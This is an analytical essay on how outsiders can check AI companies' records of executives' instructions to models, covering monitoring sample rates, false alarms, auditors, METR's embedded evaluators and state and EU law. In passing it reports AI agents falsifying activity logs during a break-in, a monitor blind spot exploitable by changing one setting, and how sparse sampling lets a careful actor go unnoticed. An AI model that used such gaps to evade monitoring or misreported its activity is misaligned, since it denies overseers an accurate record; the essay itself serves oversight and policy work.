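The break-ins came to light through a rival's announcement, the stolen key through an outside tip, and the unmonitored agents through missing jobs. Anthropic may have better examples that it can't disclose. The Next Web reports that Anthropic fully redacted one incident that Claude, when asked to review the draft, judged among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Still, offline review checks only a sample, which partly explains why it so seldom catches such incidents first.

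Suppose a company reads a random 5 per cent of the entries in its log, and its reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the bad ones they read. The chance of catching any particular bad entry is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If somebody gives ten bad instructions, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

All ten therefore go unnoticed about two times in three. The next table repeats the calculation for the rates at which Anthropic's monitors read different kinds of traffic. The 80 per cent figure is still an assumption, and the table does not account for any overlap between the monitors.

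| Share of entries read | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.02% | 0.16% |

At the 0.2 per cent rate, someone would have to give more than 430 bad instructions before they had a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Sampling at this rate can reveal a common problem, such as a behaviour that a model shows in thousands of conversations, but it is close to useless for catching one careful person.

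The top row overstates the chance of catching the culprit because it treats each reading as independent. An excuse that fools a monitor once will probably fool it every time, as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation did. If the monitor recognises either all ten instructions or none, full coverage catches the culprit only 80 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent coverage, the same assumption lowers the chance only from 34 to 32 per cent. A company should therefore read more instructions if it reads very few, and add a different kind of reader if it already reads them all.

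All these figures also hold only if a bad instruction looks bad by itself. The executive's four requests looked suspicious only side by side. A random 5 per cent of entries would have a 1.4 per cent chance of including two or more of them, and about a six-in-a-million chance of including all four. If the company instead picked 5 per cent of its people at random and read everything they had asked over the six weeks, it would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing all four, for about the same amount of reading. It could raise those odds by picking people with power over training more often than others.

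AI reviewers make it possible to read everything, which is what Anthropic's plan for central records implies. Then the difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a log has a million entries, of which ten are bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That sounds like an excellent monitor, but it produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten bad entries, fewer than 1 per cent of its flags are real:

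10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0099

If it catches eight of the ten, the share is 0.8 per cent. A team that picked 50 of those flags at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the eight. Anthropic's researchers, with their 50 runs a week, do better than this only if the summaries put the worst cases first.

The wide search for internet access was an extreme case. The four serious incidents consisted of seven runs, or one run for every 1.3 million of the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage picked out. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need more than 800 working years to read them all.

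According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's second-stage filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported cases it also discarded most of the real flags. In the example, it would reduce 1,000 false alarms to about five. If all eight real flags survived, 60 per cent of the flags that reached a reviewer would be real. If only three survived, the share would still be 36 per cent, and reviewers would have no way of knowing that seven of the ten bad instructions had been missed.

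People make the same error when most of what they see is harmless. In its August update, Anthropic described automated checks on its training environments, where a flaw can teach a model to cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer who has correctly dismissed the last 200 flags will find it hard to examine the next one carefully, especially if it concerns a senior colleague with a plausible explanation.

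A company can measure how many bad transcripts its review process misses by planting fabricated ones and counting how many reach a human reader. GovAI wants companies to publish that figure. It criticised Anthropic for reporting only how often monitors flagged such transcripts at the first step, since later filters can still discard them. The August report seems to partly close this gap, at least for misbehaving models. To test for abuse by people, the planted transcripts would have to include well-worded instructions from employees with authorised access, and some should carry an executive's name.

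## Who outside a company can check its records?

A log of executives' instructions restrains them only if people they do not control can read it. Four kinds of people might do this: internal auditors who report to the board, outside auditors the company hires, evaluators who work in its offices, and government staff. Most checking so far has been for models that misbehave, and little of it would catch a model that faithfully carries out an executive's bad order.

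| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Looks at executives' orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | In principle everything, including logs | An employee, but one who reports to the board | None | Could, if the board agrees |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | An outsider whom the company usually pays | Usually a summary or a redacted report | Could, if the contract covers it |
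| Embedded evaluator | Like that of a senior safety employee | An outsider who works among the staff | Own report, minus the company's redactions | Not so far |
| Government staff | What the company agrees to, unless a law compels more | Independent of the company, but not of the government | Depends on the government | Not so far |

### Auditors who report to the board

Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. The auditors are usually employees, but they report directly to the board, so a manager cannot hide what they find. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which such a team could work in an AI company. At the model level, it would check whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound and whether safety filters withstand attacks. At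 the system level, it would check access controls, monitoring and whether the logs record what they should. At the governance level, it would examine who can approve a release, who is told about problems and who can override a control.

An executive's misuse of a model would show up mainly at the system and governance levels. These levels are also cheaper to audit than the model itself, and the results stay valid for longer because the rules on who may override a control seldom change. A finding about a model can go out of date as soon as somebody discovers a new way around its filters.

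Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts could confirm that a company forbids executives from using guardrail-free models without approval, but not that executives obey the rule. To check that, they would need technical records such as logs, and interviews with staff. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team where an internal head of audit handles the most sensitive material and outside specialists add expertise and credibility.

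Of the four kinds of checker, internal auditors have the broadest remit for catching an executive's bad order. But the board approves their plan and receives their report, so a chief executive whose allies fill the board can keep his own conduct out of the plan, and the auditors cannot go to the public instead. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's 2024 warning that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-run companies. In December 2025, they also saw little evidence that anyone was providing this kind of assurance about how AI developers govern themselves.

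### What a hired auditor can conclude

An auditor who has read only a company's published materials and one who has searched its servers can both report that they found nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

| Level | How the auditor works | What she can conclude | Feasible now? |
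|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer assumptions | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
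| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems, processes and risks | More about the whole company, but not that it has told the truth | No |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The company has not deceived her about anything that matters | No |

For many claims, an auditor can reasonably start from the company's own information. An engineer who reports how often a filter fails usually has little reason to lie about it. But if the claim is that the company's leaders have behaved properly, those leaders may control the information used to check it. An auditor can rule out deception by them only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is technically or organisationally possible yet.

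Their proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. An executive's abuse of his own company's model would count as deliberate misuse, although their example is a cyberattack and they do not single out executives. They want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety. The auditors would see governance records, learn how the company allocates its computing power and interview staff. This access would give them much of what they would need to investigate an executive, if their contract required it.

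Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, in either direction. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Under the proposal, the public might get only a summary or a redacted version of the report, while the full report would go to the board, the company's executives and sometimes a regulator. A report that concerns an executive should go to the board and the regulator before the executive sees it.

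### Evaluators with desks in the building

METR's staff member found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. For example, changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from software that the monitors did not cover. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An employee might have been able to use it to hide an agent's work.

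*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), uses this case to argue for giving evaluators access like an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. It sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, alignment of models | At least all three |
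| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
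| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | The safety employee, then the board, and in time the government if the others fail to act |

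Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay at AI companies permanently because the companies change their models, monitors and permissions so often that a finding can soon be out of date. A company that chooses the dates of evaluations may also invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The United States keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant, and bank examiners work continuously inside the country's largest banks.

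Every quarter, the evaluators would publish their findings, evidence and doubts, along with any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan listing the recommendations it would adopt.

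Evaluators would examine three areas, all of which concern models and agents. They would test whether an agent escapes its limits or deceives its users, not whether an executive gave it an improper order. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to cover more subjects later, such as the security of model weights and compliance with any agreed limits on the pace of development, but they don't mention executives' orders. Adding those orders would mostly require changing the evaluators' instructions, because the proposed access already includes agent logs, permission records and interviews with staff. The route for complaints would also have to change, because a complaint about the chief executive would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who probably reports to the chief executive.

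Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, doubts that access to records is enough. He says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Yet staff may censor themselves when evaluators are around, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the team it audits. By that standard, a team of AI engineers is not equipped to audit executives, because it might not know that a real continuity plan would have needed the board's approval.

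Working alongside a company's staff can also make evaluators less independent. Chiodo expects evaluators who go to Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could periodically review their findings. This would help correct bias in what the evaluators write, but would be less useful for spotting what they decide not to investigate.

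### What companies have agreed to so far

METR has negotiated three rounds of access, each on different terms. The first was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could make public. METR controlled the wording of the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval.

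METR made large concessions in return. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

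The pilot assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. An executive who uses agents in a plot knows about them and has given permission, so they fall outside this definition, and the pilot was not designed to detect such a plot.

The second round, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, was also about the behaviour of models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, which cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant data in OpenAI's systems, and they estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that OpenAI could remove confidential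 information, and that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented. The investigators stated that nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing apart from the cuts they had marked.

Anthropic opened the third round in October, when it gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got desks, company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows outsiders the evidence and has them publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

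The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

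METR was also able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Readers can learn METR's conclusions but have to take much of its evidence on trust. Both documents are about how far AI speeds up AI research, and neither is an audit of what Anthropic's executives asked its models to do.

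### The dispute over what auditors may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two ideas under discussion were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

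*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not apply to all its work with evaluators, since those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large. According to the sources, both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

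Secondhand accounts disagree about the contracts that Reuters saw. Stan writes that one lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital reports that some forbid this. Radar Digital's version is more plausible, because a company worried about trade secrets would be unlikely to agree to such publication.

Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's reports is a bigger problem than redaction, because it lets Anthropic block an entire report. A new firm may also be especially keen to be invited back. Anthropic's embedded evaluators include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work, though it said when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not be funded this way.

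Redactions would be hard to check in an audit of instructions, because the same sentence can reveal both a trade secret and an abuse. The executive who wanted 5,000 training examples in his favour had to describe how and when to add them to the next model's training. Anthropic could fairly call those details confidential. Amodei has said his company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

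One remedy would be to agree beforehand on a few sentences that the company may never cut. For example, the evaluators could always report that an executive had given a model an order that broke company policy, that they had told the board, and whether the board had acted. These disclosures would not help a rival train a model.

Companies also worry that a court could force them to disclose an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A written audit of executives' orders would be at least as useful to someone suing an AI company, so the company's lawyers may advise against commissioning one.

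### Government staff

Government inspectors do not depend on the company for income, and a law can give them access that no contract would. Without such a law, they need the company's consent. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. A government laboratory that cannot get access to a model is unlikely to be shown the instructions that executives give the model.

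Washington's evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This need not stop them from exposing a company's chief executive who gave a bad instruction, but it matters much more if the instruction came from the government or from an executive whom the government wants to protect.

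Semafor reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and the right have jointly asked for its release. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework lets officials read a company's instruction logs. The known disputes with Britain's institute are about testing models, and testing would not show whether the wrong person is using a model that works as intended.

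### Testing a claim about executives

Suppose a developer tells its board that no executive used a model without guardrails between July and September. An auditor could disprove this with one log entry, but to support it she has to rule out every way an executive might have accessed one. For that, she needs at least the following:

1. A list of the executives and every account that could act for them, including their assistants' logins and the service accounts that run their scheduled agents.
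2. A list of every copy of a guardrail-free model that existed during the quarter, including ordinary models that somebody had fine-tuned or run with the filters off.
3. Records of who could open or copy each of these models, and who changed those permissions.
4. A log of every session on them, with the person, the time and the model.
5. Checkpoints of that log that an outside witness collected during the quarter.
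6. A separate count of the work these models did, from a system that the executives cannot alter.
7. Permission to test the log herself, and to talk to the engineers who run the servers without their managers in the room.

She does not need to read any prompts, because the claim is about who used the models and not what they asked. That removes most of the company's usual reasons for refusing access. She also does not need to sample the sessions, because she can search every session for the listed accounts in seconds.

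For her own test, she would use a model without guardrails through every route she could find, then check whether each session appeared in the log. METR's discovery about the single setting shows why this test is worth doing. She would also ask the engineers whether anyone had wanted a private copy.

The outside auditor's hardest task is to show that the log is complete, and her best test is to compare it with the separate count of tokens. If the log accounts for 99.5 per cent of the quarter's 6 billion tokens, the missing 30 million could be 1,000 conversations of 30,000 tokens each. Until somebody explains the gap, she can't confirm that no executive used the models.

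The count would also leave out a copy that somebody had taken away and run on other computers. The records of who copied the weights might reveal this, unless the person who took them also controlled those records. At most, she could honestly sign a statement that she found no session by the listed people on the listed models, that 0.5 per cent of the models' output remained unexplained, and that she had no sign of any other copy. The board would learn much more from that than from the company's own assurance, and it would know to ask about the missing 30 million tokens.

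## What does the law require companies to record and disclose?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to record what its own staff tell its models to do. The European Union will require automatic logs for certain uses of AI, starting in December 2027. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but they let the companies decide what records to keep.

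| Law | Does it cover internal use? | Does it require a record of instructions? | Who receives information? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027) | Only for listed uses, such as hiring | It requires event logs, which may leave instructions out | Authorities that ask and give reasons | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
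| California's SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Yes, through risk assessments | No | The state's emergency office, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, through risk assessments | No | An office in the state's financial regulator, in confidence | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Yes, through risk assessments | No | The state's emergency agency, plus an outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |

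### Event logs in the European Union

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how powerful the model is. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous and monitor its performance.

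Article 12 lists exact log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result, but they don't have to show who ordered the search.

Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Suppose a manager in France tells a hiring system to mark down applicants over 50. The log might show that the ranking criteria changed on a certain day, but Article 12 does not expressly require it to include the manager's name or exact words. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the employer may have lawfully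 deleted the log.

No company has to comply with these articles yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The new date for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules is 2 August 2028.

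Even then, the logging rules probably wouldn't cover the executive who had a research agent write 5,000 training examples in his own favour. The Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Writing training data also isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The rules would apply if he used AI to decide which of his European employees to dismiss.

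The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also covers how companies use their models internally. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for such models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the code with the laws of California and New York. All three require developers to plan how they will manage risks from internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. A developer can write such a report without keeping a record of each instruction.

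### California's narrow definition of risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

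*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

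The framework and the summaries need to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

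Those last words exclude much of what a bad principal might order. An attack on a power grid can count if a model carries it out by itself, but probably doesn't if an executive directs it step by step, because a human is supervising. A secret loyalty might count as evading the users' control, but only if it caused enough deaths or damage, so a bloodless seizure of power could fall outside the definition.

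SB 53 applies even less to orders from the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A federal agency that wanted to hide its use of a model from California could try to add a confidentiality term to its contract with the developer.

### Which incidents would a company have to report?

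A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

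Most of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 do not seem to meet SB 53's definition of an incident. The company's filters against biological weapons were off for about 50,000 contractors, but the law does not count a missing safeguard as an incident if no harm follows. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did far less than $1 billion of damage, so they would count only if a model had deceived the company in the way the law describes. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting the definition when they falsified their activity logs during the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI itself would initially decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

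The deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic found one break-in about seven months after it happened. Even if that incident had qualified, a report in the eighth month would have been on time. A company that seldom reads its logs will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

The public learns little from incident reports or internal-use summaries because California exempts both from its public records law. The state's reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

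### A company's own promise

The strongest legal basis for an instruction log in California is a promise in the company's framework. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a framework says that every session on a guardrail-free model goes into a log that internal auditors read. If an executive then used such a model without logging the session, the company would have broken the law as well as its own policy.

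This also gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic's goal of centralised records is worded so loosely that a violation would be hard to prove, even if the roadmap containing it counted as part of the framework. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

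*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. For logging, this may be the most important of its remaining choices, because nobody can check a vague promise. One author has since joined the state's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

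So far, the state has only weak means of checking whether companies comply. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the right to inspect a company or ask for its logs. The attorney general can sue and seek records in court, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

### The employee who sees the log

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of the law's transparency rules. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

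At least once a quarter, the company must share the anonymous reports and its responses to them with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report. The proposals for embedded evaluators have no such rule for complaints about a chief executive.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the logging servers and notices that an hour of logs is missing may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from the protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. This is a large gap, since one company's models can have 50,000 contractors as users.

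### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including the narrow definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Developers need the regulator's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The regulator may pass those summaries to other government bodies and may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. But New York requires no independent audit, and the Act has no whistleblower protection.

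The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to register from 2027 and undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as unique among the three states. The auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other, but the company can pay for the audit if the fee does not depend on the result.

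The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary to judge whether the company has complied with the Act, including whether it follows its own framework. She must also assess its internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. She has a strong claim to see an instruction log if the company committed to keeping one in its framework, but if the framework doesn't mention one, the company can argue that she doesn't need to see it. The company can also require her to read materials on its premises and restrict her notes and copies.

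The company and the auditor keep the full report. The company publishes a redacted version within 30 days and sends the same version to the state. If officials ask for access, the company may still redact what it gives them. For example, if an auditor discovered that an executive had used an unlogged model, the company could try to redact the details as a trade secret before the attorney general read them. It would have to describe and justify the redaction, so officials would at least know where to ask questions.

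The audit is the Illinois law's real addition to what California's SB 53 requires. SB 53 already provides for an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, in nearly identical wording, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California.

### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

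*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a more detailed plan. Developers would tell the government in confidence how far they have automated their own research, every quarter and whenever something important changed. The government would publish a combined report once a year and could order an examination if it had cause. Accredited private firms would do much of the checking under government supervision. Developers could choose the firm for routine checks, but the government would assign some audits.

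In October the group put forward a framework on the same subject. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework, which was still only a proposal, would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

Filings about automation could show where AI agents have replaced employees who would have seen an executive's orders, though not what those orders were. If a company reported that agents now did 90 per cent of the work on its next model, a regulator could ask how many people were able to direct those agents and who reviewed their instructions. If only three people could direct the agents and nobody reviewed the instructions, that would justify an examination even before anyone had found a bad order.

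The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in December 2026 ("The strongest AI bills yet") that the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR's evaluators work at Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas a company could not remove government evaluators. However, government evaluators would answer to an administration that might itself be giving the model instructions.

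### Summaries

A law could give outsiders a summary of the records, the records themselves after an incident, or permanent access to everything. Current American law relies mostly on summaries. They cost little to produce, expose few secrets, and require someone at the company to think about internal use and sign a statement that must not be misleading. A regulator with a small staff can also read them all.

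To make summaries more useful, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. On a fixed schedule, a company can announce a model before its next summary is due. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company files every 13 weeks and starts using a model at a random point between filings, six weeks of internal use will include a filing date about 46 per cent of the time (6/13). In the other 54 per cent of cases, the regulator would receive no summary covering the model until after the announcement.

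The guide also covers signs of insider threats, which it suggests companies report mainly to regulators, in confidence. That is the right place for a warning about an executive, but someone at the company still has to write it, and that person may report to the executive or need the executive's approval for the final text. A summary is therefore less reliable on the conduct of the company's leaders than on faults they would like to fix.

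### Records after an incident

Under the second approach, officials could demand the relevant part of the log after something had gone wrong. Companies could keep most trade secrets private, because an investigation into what one agent did in March would not require the training plans from June. Officials would also have to state a reason, which would make it harder for a government to search a company's records for something it can use.

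None of the three state laws creates this right. An incident report needs to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Access to records after an incident also depends on a rule requiring companies to keep them. By the time Anthropic found its earliest known break-in, a company that kept logs only for the EU's six-month minimum could have deleted the evidence.

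The choice of trigger matters as much as the access. If officials have to wait for 50 casualties, they will see the executive's instructions only after his disloyal model has done enormous harm. A better trigger for this kind of abuse would be a breach of procedure, such as a missing approval for a change to training data, a gap in the log, or unauthorized use of a model without guardrails. A company can report these signs that the check has failed before anyone is hurt.

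### Permanent access to the raw logs

With permanent access, officials would not have to rely on a company to notice a problem or describe it fairly. They could connect four requests spread over six weeks, as the reviewer did in the executive's case, and nobody under suspicion would choose which entries the officials saw. Of the three approaches, only this one doesn't depend on staff to report the most powerful people in their own company.

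It is also the most dangerous. Instructions to research agents can contain a company's training methods, its unreleased plans and the software flaws that its models have found. Keeping copies from several developers together would give spies and criminals one place to steal them from. Government systems do get breached. Nextgov reported in October that the FBI had removed a contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.

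The volume of transcripts is another obstacle. Anthropic needed software and its own model to search 481 million of them. An agency would need similar tools, and if it borrowed them from the company it was inspecting, it would be relying on that company's model for information about the company's leaders.

Officials could also abuse what they read. They could pass methods to a favoured competitor, look for employees who had criticised the government, or threaten to release embarrassing conversations unless a company cooperated. This threat is stronger if the government also controls when models are released. Americans for Responsible Innovation (the same blueprint) describes the Trump administration as regularly blocking releases using unspecified criteria. The administration had also kept secret the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework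 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy makes the government a poor choice as the only reader of everybody else's instructions.

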